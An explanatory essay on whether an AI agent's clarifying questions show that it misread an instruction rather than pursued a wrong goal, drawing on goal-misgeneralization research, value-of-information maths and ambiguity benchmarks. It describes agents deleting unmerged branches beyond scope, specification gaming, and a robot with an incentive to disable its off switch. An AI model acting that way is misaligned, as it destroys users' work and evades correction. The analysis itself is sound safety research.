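# Clarifying questions and expressed uncertainty as evidence that an AI system misread an instruction rather than pursued a wrong goal

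## Misreading an instruction and pursuing a wrong goal

An instruction-following AI system is a program that tries to carry out requests made in ordinary language. Most such systems today use a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train the model further on conversations so that its continuations read as an assistant's replies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, describes the assistant's input as a list of messages from the company, the application's developer and the user. The assistant can also call tools, which are programs that run code, fetch a web page or send an email, and each tool's output is added to the conversation as another message. A system that works through many such steps on its own is usually called an agent. The harness is the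 software around the model that gives it tools, assembles its input and runs the actions it chooses.

An AI system that follows instructions has to interpret them before it can act. OpenAI wants its models to consider both the literal wording and the intent behind it. A user who pastes in an error message probably wants an explanation, and one who pastes in code with failing tests probably wants a fix, even if neither says so.

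Suppose a user rewords a familiar instruction, and the agent asks what the user means or says it is unsure. The agent may have had trouble with the words while otherwise trying to do as it was told. To judge how well its response supports that explanation, we need to tell apart several failures that can look identical from outside.

### Wrong goals and failed abilities

Two of these failures already have names in machine learning, and the clearest example comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to train an agent to play CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved it to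 random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct, but in training "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same amount, and the agent had learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call the reward the designers chose the intended objective, *R*, and the reward the agent appears to optimize the behavioural objective, *R′*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps acting capably in a changed environment but scores badly on *R* because it appears to optimize some *R′* that differs from *R* (they also give a statistical test for this). In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.

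*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but not later. Almost every real problem meets both. An agent may still learn the intended objective, but good performance in training cannot rule out that it learned the proxy instead.

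Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, widened the definition to any learning system and added the condition that the system must also be capable of the *intended* task in the new situation. If it is not, they count the result as a capability failure. The definition of "capable" is only provisional and causes problems of its own.

Their running example is an agent in a three-dimensional world that has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. The order changes each episode, and the agent does not know it at the start. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner called the "expert" visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always takes a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and kept collecting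 penalties, though it still avoided obstacles as skilfully as before. It could observe its past rewards, so it had enough evidence to stop following and start exploring.

The researchers also flipped the same agent's view of the world upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. That is a capability failure, and a fairly harmless one, because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends up with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas following the anti-expert leads to a large negative reward. Langosco and colleagues argue that, in general, incompetence risks only accidents, while an agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

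Shah and colleagues judge whether an agent is pursuing a wrong goal by whether its behaviour can be viewed as performing some other task well, even if it doesn't represent a goal internally or want anything. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, pointed out that the examples known at that time showed no more than this, since researchers could observe what a system did but not what it had learned. She also found that a wrong goal is often hard to distinguish from a failed ability in practice. For example, a system might learn from its training pictures that a tumour photographed next to a ruler is malignant. It will then do badly at spotting malignant tumours in more varied pictures, which can be described as competently finding rulers or as incompetently finding cancer.

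The agents in these games do not take instructions in words, so the idea has to be adapted to systems that do. Shah and colleagues offer a possible case in InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained from human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps the training questions were mostly innocent, so that "give an informative answer" scored as well as "give an informative answer if the question is harmless". But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, and they may have preferred answers like that one. In that case the feedback was faulty, and researchers call the result specification gaming, which they distinguish from goal misgeneralization. Telling a wrong goal from a misreading is much the same problem whether the goal came from good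 or faulty feedback.

### Readings that go wrong

An interpretation failure is a different sort of fault, in which the system forms a wrong or unsettled reading of the instruction but would do the intended task if it had the right reading. The second condition matters most because it means the system has the necessary skill and would use it as intended, so the fault lies in the step from the words to the task.

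Some requests are easier to misread than others. An ambiguous request has two or more reasonable readings. For example, "book a table for next Friday", said on a Wednesday, may mean in two days or in nine. An underspecified request leaves out something the system needs to do what the user intends. "Book a table for seven o'clock this evening" does not say how many people are coming. A rewording changes the words but keeps the meaning, as when the user says "reserve a table for seven o'clock tonight" instead. This adds no doubt about what the user wants, although a system may still handle the new wording worse.

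Researchers define "underspecified" in different ways. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, uses the term for both tasks with an ambiguous part and tasks with a missing part, and pairs each with a fully specified version of the same task. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context together do not settle which sequence of actions the user intends. Including context is useful because it can supply a missing detail. If the user has booked for four every week since January, the agent can probably infer the number for a new booking that omits it.

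A system given such a request can ask the user a clarifying question, before or during the work, about what the user wants. The clarification rate in *AM-Bench* also counts requests for permission, but not the system's checks on its own work. Expressed uncertainty covers any statement of doubt by the system, including clarifying questions, hedges, stated assumptions and confidence numbers. When the user's intent is unclear, OpenAI asks its models to give a robust answer or a safe guess if they can, with stated assumptions and clarifying questions as appropriate.

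A system can also guess silently, settling on one reading and acting on it without telling the user that there was a choice. Coding models do this. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tests whether a model given the same vague programming task many times writes programs that do different things, which would reveal the vagueness. It uses three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and altered versions of standard programming exercises. It identifies a failure in which the model commits to a single wrong interpretation and gives no sign that the task description was incomplete.

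### The stale branches

A made-up example will help distinguish these failures. Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which can contain separate lines of work called branches. A developer opens a branch to try out a change without touching the main version, and merges it back when the change is ready. The branch is then no longer needed, because the main version contains everything that was in it. But an unmerged branch may hold the only copy of somebody's work.

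A user tells a coding agent to "delete the stale branches", meaning the ones already merged. Besides the main branch, the repository has eleven branches, all untouched for months. The team has merged eight of them, and the other three contain unfinished work, so the agent should delete only the eight. Three different agents given this instruction might each delete all eleven.

The misreader takes "stale" to mean "nobody has touched it lately", which is an ordinary sense of the word. This is an interpretation failure, because the system could have looked up which branches the team had merged and would have done so if it had known that merging was what counted.

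The blind agent correctly reads the instruction as a request to delete merged branches, but its harness provides only a list of branch names and dates, with no way to query merge status. The agent therefore uses age as the best clue available. This is a capability failure, because no other goal or reading of the instruction would have let it do the job reliably.

The shrinker aims at the smallest possible repository. Its developers rewarded it for tidying up, and their feedback was correct in that it would have penalized the loss of any unmerged work. But every spare branch in the training repositories had already been merged, so the penalty never applied, and making the repository as small as possible scored as well as the behaviour they wanted. The shrinker can query merge status, and if asked, it might even explain what the user most likely means by "stale", but it still deletes everything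 it has permission to delete. This is goal misgeneralization, like the run to the right in CoinRun.

The user sees the same eleven deletions in the repository afterwards in each case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar real request, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local ones. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) presents a benchmark of 69 task families based on vague instructions for running software systems. It counts actions on the wrong target separately from actions that exceed the scope of the request.

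### Why the diagnosis matters

Each of the three agents needs a different repair. For the misreader, it may be enough to reword the instruction as "delete the branches that we have already merged", or to answer the agent if it asks whether "stale" means merged or merely old. *LHAW* (2026) measures how much asking helps. It removes information from long tasks and gives the agent a tool for asking the user, with the original, complete instructions available to that tool. It then compares how far the agent's performance drops without the information and how much of that loss the agent can recover by asking.

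Better wording does nothing for the blind agent, which had the right reading from the start. It needs a working query.

The shrinker is harder to fix. A stricter instruction might restrain it this time, if training also rewarded obeying explicit limits, but the aim would remain and could surface in the next loosely worded task. There is also little reason to expect more information to help. The agent behind the anti-expert received a penalty at each wrong sphere, about as direct a correction as an environment can give, and still kept following the anti-expert. Changing the training did help in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. The equivalent for the shrinker would be to include repositories with unmerged branches in its training.

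Making a system more competent is the usual response to poor performance, but it can make things worse when the system is pursuing a wrong goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model, *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁), predicts the next state of the world from the present state and a possible action. A reward model, *p*(*r*ₜ | *s*ₜ), estimates how good each predicted state would be. The agent uses the transition model to predict the results of different courses of action, scores them with the reward model and picks the best. If the agent fails because it predicts badly, a better transition model will probably help. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, better predictions let the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently. The upgrade that helps the blind agent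 would also help the shrinker find more ways to save space, perhaps among old releases or in the project's history.

Not every classification of AI failures separates a misreading from a wrong goal. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists "misaligned goals" as one broad category of risk, which includes an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Mistakes made after the assistant has understood the task go into a separate category, execution errors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, finds the scheme reasonable overall but thinks "misaligned goals" should be subdivided by why the model is trying to do the wrong thing. The broad category makes some sense, since the files are gone either way, but the remedies OpenAI lists for it don't all suit both failures. Asking clarifying questions, for example, would help an assistant that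 misunderstood the desktop request but has no obvious effect on one that understood it and pursued a different goal.

A wrong diagnosis does harm in either direction. Developers who mistake a misread instruction for a wrong goal may spend weeks retraining a system that needed one more word in its instructions. The opposite mistake is easier to make and harder to notice. A user who thinks an agent with a wrong goal only misread the request will rewrite the request and might run it on a repository where the team happens to have merged every branch. The result there is flawless, so the user gives the agent access to the rest of the company's code.

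## The argument from a question to a misreading

Suppose that one of the agents in the branch example stops before deleting anything and asks whether "stale" means merged or merely old. The natural conclusion is that it had trouble with the word and otherwise meant to do what the user wanted. The reasoning behind that conclusion goes like this:

1. Misreading an instruction and pursuing a wrong goal are distinct, so evidence can favour one over the other.
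2. A system that is torn between readings gains from asking which one the user means.
3. A system with a settled wrong goal gains little from asking, because the answer would not change what it does.
4. A clarifying question is therefore more likely after a misreading than under a wrong goal, and so it is evidence of a misreading.

The last line follows only if we also assume that systems tend to ask when they would benefit from asking. Even then, the conclusion is about likelihoods, so a question can be evidence of a misreading but can't prove one.

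### What an answer is worth

The claim about torn systems comes from decision theory, where the value of a piece of information is how much it improves a later decision. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which studies when agents should ask questions during long tasks, traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply it to a language-model agent that must either ask the user a question or commit to an action.

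The agent has a belief *b*, which gives a probability *b*(*θ*) to each thing *θ* that the user might want. *U*(*θ*, *a*) measures how good action *a* would be if the user wanted *θ*. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(*θ*) *U*(*θ*, *a*), summing over *θ*.

A question *q* could bring several answers *y*, and each would leave the agent with an updated belief *b*′. The value of the question is what the agent can expect after hearing the answer, minus what it can expect now:

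VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *q*, *b*) *V*(*b*′) − *V*(*b*), summing over *y*.

The agent then subtracts the cost of bothering the user and asks only if something is left over.

Suppose, for example, that the agent gives a probability of 0.6 to "nobody has touched them lately" and 0.4 to "already merged". Acting on the right reading scores 10, acting on the wrong one scores −20, and asking a question subtracts 1. If the agent acts on the likelier reading, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it asks, and the user's answer shows which reading is right, it scores 10 − 1 = 9. Doing nothing scores 0, so asking is the best of the three options.

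Now suppose the agent is 98% sure that "stale" means untouched. Acting is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4, which is more than the 9 it would get from asking, so it deletes all eleven branches without asking, even though it has misunderstood the user. With these numbers, an agent stops asking once its confidence passes about 97%, whether or not its reading is correct. The argument therefore applies only to misreaders that are in doubt, because a confident misreader has no more reason to ask than an agent that understood the instruction.

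Doubt alone doesn't make a question worthwhile either. If the agent in the earlier example is still split 0.6 to 0.4, but acting on the wrong reading is worth 9 because the user would be nearly as happy with the result, then acting now yields 9.6 and asking yields 9, so the agent acts without asking. Dong and colleagues point out that many existing methods have the model ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold, whatever is at stake. Their tests included a guessing game in which naming the right animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing the right disease was worth 10. Across all their tasks and several penalties per question, the value-of-information rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

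The user's chance to correct a mistake also matters. Suppose the deletions are easy to undo, so that a wrong first attempt followed by the user's correction reduces the value of the outcome by only 2. Acting first is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 − 2) = 9.2, again more than asking.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that makes this comparison. It uses a language model to list things the user might want, simulates the user's replies and asks only if asking has the higher expected value. The researchers tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, they compared a version in which the first answer was final with one in which the user could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer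 clarifications in total, counting the corrections. Every other method tested needed more. So an agent with real doubts about an instruction may reasonably act first and wait for the user to object.

### Why the answer is worth little to a system with a wrong goal

The shrinker's goal is the smallest possible repository, and what the user meant by "stale" doesn't affect the repository's size. Suppose deleting all eleven branches is worth 10 to the shrinker and deleting eight is worth 7. Its best option before asking is to delete all eleven, and this doesn't change whether the user answers "merged" or "old". Asking therefore gains the shrinker nothing and still reduces its total by 1.

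Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that, leaving aside any penalty for asking, a question can never lower the expected reward of an agent that chooses the best action given the answer. The gain is zero if the agent would take the same action whatever the answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a decision framework for assistants that act on their own initiative, states more broadly that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's belief, its authorization, or the value of its later actions.

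That list includes authorization because a user's reply can also grant permission, which a shrinker might use even if it has no use for the meaning of "stale". Wrong goals can also involve asking questions for their own sake. One language model that Shah and colleagues tested asked for information it did not need. So the third premise is reasonable when a system asks what the user meant and its goal does not depend on the answer, but it is weaker for questions in general.

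Training can weaken it further by rewarding the question itself. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model, the "clarifier", to put questions to the user on behalf of a separate agent. After each tool call the clarifier reads the conversation *x* and either asks a question *Q* or passes. If it asks, a simulated user gives an answer *A*, and the clarifier receives a reward of

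*R* = (1/*L*) [log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)].

Here *G* is a written description of the user's true goal, *L* is its length in tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes), and *P* is the probability that the model assigns to that description. The reward is positive if the exchange raised this probability and zero if the clarifier asked nothing. A useless question can lower the probability and earn a negative reward. The simulated user had to withhold details unless asked a specific, relevant question, because otherwise the clarifier could have earned rewards for vague questions.

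Deng and colleagues attached the clarifier to five agents doing retail and airline tasks. It asked about 1.2 questions per task, and the agents' average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. A larger model without the special training asked more than twice as many questions, and the agents did slightly worse with it than with no clarifier.

But the reward depends on what the clarifier learns about the user's goal, not on what the agent does next. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is the special case of their calculation in which reducing uncertainty replaces the task reward. They also built a version of REVOIR based on information gain. With Llama-3.1-8B, it asked up to nine questions per query, but its answers were no better than REVOIR's. A shrinker trained with a reward like this would have a reason to ask what "stale" means and could still delete everything afterwards.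 The problem is even clearer in Deng and colleagues' system, where one model asks and another acts. A shrinker with a clarifier attached might ask nearly as often as a misreader with one, so the user would learn very little about the agent from the question.

### How far a question should change our minds

A likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of the evidence. For a question, it is

*P*(ask | misreading) / *P*(ask | wrong goal).

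The odds of a misreading after the question are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Nobody has measured these probabilities for the branch example, so the figures are invented. Suppose that three misreadings in ten leave an agent torn, that a torn agent asks five times out of six, and that a confident misreader never asks. Then *P*(ask | misreading) is 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.25. Suppose also that agents with a wrong goal ask such a question 5% of the time. The table gives the results for this agent and for a more talkative one, starting from even odds.

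| Invented chance of asking after a misreading | Invented chance of asking with a wrong goal | What the agent does | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | Asks | 5 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | Stays silent | 0.79 | 44% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | Asks | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | Stays silent | 0.80 | 44% |

The talkative agent asks more than twice as often as the quiet agent after a misreading, but its questions are much weaker evidence of a misreading because it also asks half the time when it has a wrong goal. Silence from either agent is only weak evidence. The quiet agent is silent after 75% of misreadings and in 95% of cases with a wrong goal, so its silence lowers the probability of a misreading only from 50% to 44%.

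Real systems differ widely in how often they ask for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents sought very little, while some untrained clarifiers in Deng and colleagues' tests asked four or five times per task. Neither group compared systems that misread a request with systems that had a wrong goal, so these rates don't give the ratio.

The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. Suppose the developers have already seen the agent delete unmerged work under several clear instructions, and they put the chance of a misreading at 10%. A question with a ratio of 5 raises that chance to 36%. They should count the question as evidence of a misreading but still think a wrong goal is more likely.

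The table also leaves out capability failures. The blind agent knows that "stale" means merged but can't look up which branches those are, so it has a good reason to ask the user for a list. If all three explanations are equally likely at first, and the blind agent asks 25% of the time, the probability of a misreading after a question is only 45%. The blind agent's question would be different, though, because it would ask which branches the team had merged, not what "stale" meant.

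What the agent asks can therefore help distinguish a misreader from a shrinker. A misreader wants to know whether "stale" means merged, whereas a shrinker would gain more from knowing which branches take up the most space. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark that makes this kind of comparison precise for some tasks by turning each decision into an optimization problem. A program can then calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. Someone who suspected a particular wrong goal could run this calculation for both the intended task and the suspected goal. A question that is useful for the intended task but useless for the suspected goal would be better evidence of a misreading than the mere fact that the agent asked something.

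### When a misreading is also a wrong goal

This argument assumes that a misreading and a wrong goal are different things, but the definition of goal misgeneralization makes that less obvious. The definition covers only models that are capable of the intended task, and Shah and colleagues count a model as capable if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with teaching it from scratch. Their examples of tuning are training the model on a small amount of extra data and finding a better way to word the input (prompt engineering).

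The misreader meets the definition once it has settled on "untouched for months". Deleting all eleven branches does not fit what the user intended, but it perfectly fits a different goal, getting rid of every branch that nobody has touched for months. The agent is also capable of the intended task, since it does it when the user rewrites the instruction as "delete the branches that we have already merged".

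Perhaps every old branch in the system's training repositories was also a merged branch, so either sense of "stale" earned full reward, and the system happened to learn the wrong one. Similarly, the CoinRun agent learned to reach the end of the level rather than the coin, because the coin was always at the end during training.

The definition is easier to apply to the CoinRun agent, whose goal comes entirely from training, than to an instruction-following system, which takes much of its goal from the prompt. Changing the prompt may bring out an ability the system already had, or it may give the system a different goal, and the definition does not distinguish between these cases. If the instruction supplies the goal, then a system that misreads the instruction has a wrong goal, at least until the episode ends.

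The objection is weaker against an agent that stops to ask. An agent that has not settled on one of two readings has not yet done anything that fits one goal better than the other, so there is no wrong goal to attribute to it. By contrast, an agent that confidently misreads an instruction rarely asks, and its behavior can be described either as a misreading or as pursuit of a wrong goal.

We can also answer the objection by separating two senses of "goal". An agent has a target in each episode, such as getting rid of eleven branches. It may also have a lasting disposition that leads it to choose one target over another. The misreader chose its target by trying to work out what the user wanted, and it would change the target if it learned that the user wanted something else. The shrinker would keep its target, because it chose without considering what the user wanted. So the argument compares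 an agent with a good disposition and a wrong or unsettled target to an agent with a bad disposition.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) mathematically models an agent with a good disposition. A robot's goal is to maximize a human's utility, but it isn't sure what that utility is. It can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal never changes, but what it does depends on what it currently believes about the human.

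The numbers from the branch example also apply to this game. If the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20, acting at once is worth −2 and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because a rational human will allow the action only if it is good. If the robot is 98% sure that the action is good, waiting is worth 9.8 and acting at once is worth 9.4. The advantage of waiting over the next-best option falls from 6 to 0.4, and subtracting even a small amount for the human's time would eliminate it.

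Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a cooperative agent has reason to defer to a human because it is uncertain what the human prefers and assumes that the human chooses well. A robot that takes its objective for granted has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) later found that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. In these models, deferring is a sign that the agent cares about the human's preferences and is unsure of them. An agent that cares just as much but is confidently mistaken has hardly any reason to defer.

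The distinction between targets and dispositions is not sharp. A mistake can be lasting without being a sign of a bad disposition. For example, an agent that misreads "stale" because it learned the wrong meaning will make the same mistake in every repository it works on. The deciding question is whether the agent would change course if it learned what the user intended.

Some cases also fall between misreading an instruction and pursuing a wrong goal. An agent might carry out the literal words of an instruction and give no weight to what the user meant. Rewording the instruction would fix each of its mistakes, just as it would for a misreader. But this agent has a wrong goal in the sense that matters here, and it has no reason to ask about the user's intent. It would look like a confident misreader until someone gave it a badly worded instruction along with clear evidence of what they wanted.

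### What behaviour alone can't settle

We cannot observe an agent's disposition directly, so we have to infer it from what the agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough for this. They were considering the opposite situation, in which a machine tries to learn what humans want by watching them, but the proof does not depend on the agent being human.

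They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's reasoning, including its biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy *π*, a rule for what the agent does in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. An observer who knows the policy would like to infer the planner and the reward function from it.

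Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the policy no matter what reward function it receives. The agent's behaviour therefore can't rule out any goal unless we assume something about how the agent plans. Watching it in more situations doesn't help, because the observer in the theorem already knows what the agent would do in all of them.

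The deletion of all eleven branches has several possible explanations. The agent may want a small repository and be good at getting one. It may want to delete only the merged branches and have misread the instruction. It may even want the repository to be as large as possible and be so bad at planning that it always does the opposite of what would achieve this. The last explanation seems ridiculous, and we might hope to exclude it by preferring simpler explanations.

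Most of the paper explains why choosing the simplest explanation does not work. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Assuming a reasonable programming language, some of the simplest explanations are useless. In one, the agent has no goal and just behaves in a fixed way. In another, it gets a reward of 1 for whatever it was going to do anyway. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image (−*p*, −*R*), in which the agent has the opposite goal and pursues it backwards. The mirror image predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple, since reversing both parts takes very little extra code.

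This theorem also applies to clarifying questions, because asking is behaviour and so is already part of the policy. If an agent asks what "stale" means and then deletes the right eight branches, every possible goal can still be paired with some planner that would have produced the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that discusses the theorem, adds that two theories with identical predictions keep the same relative probability whatever we observe, which means the likelihood ratio between them is always 1.

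The question becomes evidence once we assume something about the planner. The argument at the start of this section assumes that both kinds of agent tend to ask when an answer would help them more than asking would hinder them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", meaning that they concern what the agent wants or what counts as reasonable planning, and that observation alone can't supply them. Given such an assumption, we no longer expect the same behaviour from the misreader and the shrinker, so a question can be evidence for one over the other.

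It also means that the likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the assumption. The 5% chance that an agent with a wrong goal would ask is an average over all the ways such an agent might plan. Suppose training gave one in ten of these agents a habit of asking, so that they ask 55% of the time, while the others still ask 5% of the time. The average rises to 10%, the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 2.5, and the probability of a misreading after a question falls from 83% to 71%.

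People often make assumptions about planners, usually without noticing. If a colleague asks whether "stale" means merged, we assume they want to do the job properly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree in their judgements of what others want, and conclude that people must share some assumptions that did not come from observation. Those assumptions may work for colleagues, but an AI system's habits depend on how its developers trained it. Before inferring much from a question, it would help to know whether the training rewarded questions and how often the same system asks them when the instruction is clear.

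## Whether the doubt comes from the request or from the reader

An agent that asks about an ambiguous request has read it correctly, and nothing has failed. Under the argument so far, however, an agent torn between two readings counts as a misreader. In "delete the stale branches", for example, "stale" has two ordinary senses, and nothing in the request shows which is meant. A new colleague might also ask which one was meant, and nobody would conclude that the colleague had trouble with the words.

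The agent's question still counts against a wrong goal, because the shrinker has no use for the answer however unclear the request is. But the fix depends on where the doubt comes from. If it comes from the request, the user should word the request better and the developers should leave the agent alone. If it comes from the reader, because the agent is unsure about an instruction that a competent person would find clear, the agent needs work. Developers who confuse the two cases could train an agent not to ask questions that it should ask.

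### Who decides that a request is ambiguous

To tell whether doubt comes from the request or from the reader, we need a standard of ambiguity that doesn't depend on the agent. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) provides one of the most widely used. Paid workers searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. If they found several answers, they edited the question slightly to fit each one. A question counts as ambiguous if it ends up with more than one answer. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" is ambiguous, though it looks clear, because Wikipedia gives 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November for the release in cinemas. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets were ambiguous.

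The label therefore depends on which answers people find. Two workers often gave different answers to the same question (their lists scored 60.8 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of overlap), so a third worker checked the lists unless they already matched. Only one worker answered each training question, and the share labeled ambiguous was lower, at 47%, presumably because one person misses answers that two would find.

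In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) rechecked the labels and found that some included readings the question didn't support, while others left out plausible ones. For example, the dataset lists the question of who landed the first quadruple jump in figure skating as ambiguous because a worker also looked up the first woman to do so. But "first" has only one answer, and adding "woman" changes the question. For their own tests, they selected and checked 96 of the questions by hand and wrote four new ones.

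In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) relied on linguistics students instead. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but leaves it open if each may be married to someone else. A pair counts as ambiguous only if different readings lead to different verdicts. Two students labelled most of the pairs independently, and one of the researchers merged their labels.

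Ordinary readers largely agreed with these experts. Nine crowdworkers accepted 96.7% of the experts' readings as possible interpretations of the original sentences. But when they had to pick a single verdict for each ambiguous pair, they agreed only slightly more than chance (0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.67 once the researchers rewrote the sentences to have one meaning each. So people who disagree about what an ambiguous sentence implies can still agree that it has several readings. Asking a few programmers which readings of "delete the stale branches" are possible is therefore a better way to find out whether it is ambiguous than asking them what they would delete.

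*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) defines ambiguity more broadly, to include some limits of the reader. It has about 12,000 queries in eight categories, with labels checked by five linguistic experts. Many of the queries leave something out, such as the year in "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" But 684 are labeled ambiguous because they mention invented entities that no model could have seen in training. A model is right to ask about these, but the doubt comes from the reader, since someone who knew the entity would not need to ask.

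The best-known scores on AmbiEnt and CLAMBER come from 2023 models and tell us little about the systems of 2026. GPT-4 produced correct sets of readings for 32% of the AmbiEnt examples that people checked, compared with about 90% for the dataset's own readings. The best model on CLAMBER, a version of GPT-3.5, detected ambiguity with 57% accuracy, where guessing would get 50% (cited in Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025, *Position*). AmbigQA remains in regular use. Tang and colleagues use it, as do Su and Cardie (2026) in *Knowing but Not Showing*, which found that many models call clear questions ambiguous when asked to judge them.

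For some tasks, a program can judge whether information is missing, so no human judge is needed. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as a set of variables and logical constraints. Information is missing if the known facts leave more than one possible answer, and a program can work out which further facts would settle it. For example, if an animal can swim and might be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle, knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is enough to identify it. Models solved the benchmark's logic problems when given the missing facts, so their failures came from not getting the right information. But the method covers only underspecified tasks, and it can't be applied to a word like "stale", which no set of constraints defines.

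Whether a request seems clear depends on who judges it. Programmers who have worked together for years may all use "stale" to mean merged, so a request containing it would be clear to them. That standard is too high for an agent that has never seen them use the word. A fairer judge is a competent programmer who has seen only what the agent has seen.

### Two ways to be one bit unsure

Once we have a list of readings, we can estimate how much of a system's doubt comes from them. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, write several clarifications *C* of a request *X*, add each one to the request and collect the model's answers *Y* to every clarified version. They then pool the answers and split the total uncertainty in two:

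*H*(*Y* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *C* | *X*) + Σ *q*(*C* | *X*) *H*(*Y* | *X*, *C*), summing over *C*.

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it gives two answers equally often. The left-hand term is the entropy of the pooled answers. *I* is the mutual information between answers and clarifications, which is large when the clarified versions lead to different answers. The last term is the average uncertainty that remains after clarification, with each version weighted by its probability *q*.

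Suppose the agent must decide whether to delete an old, unmerged branch called "payment-retry". If it can see the branch's history, it will keep the branch when "stale" means merged and delete it when "stale" means untouched. If both readings are equally likely, the pooled answers are half "keep" and half "delete", which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Clarifying the request either way removes all doubt, so the whole bit comes from the request's ambiguity.

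Suppose instead that the user says "delete the branches that we have already merged", but the agent can't look up merge status and answers "delete" half the time. The total uncertainty is again 1 bit. This request has only one reading, so the agent's answers would split the same way for every clarified version, and the whole bit comes from the agent not knowing which branches were merged.

| Request | What the agent can see | Chance of answering "delete" | Total | Disagreement between versions | Left within each version |
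|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete the stale branches" | Merge status and dates | 0% if "stale" means merged, 100% if untouched | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| "Delete the branches that we have already merged" | Names only | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
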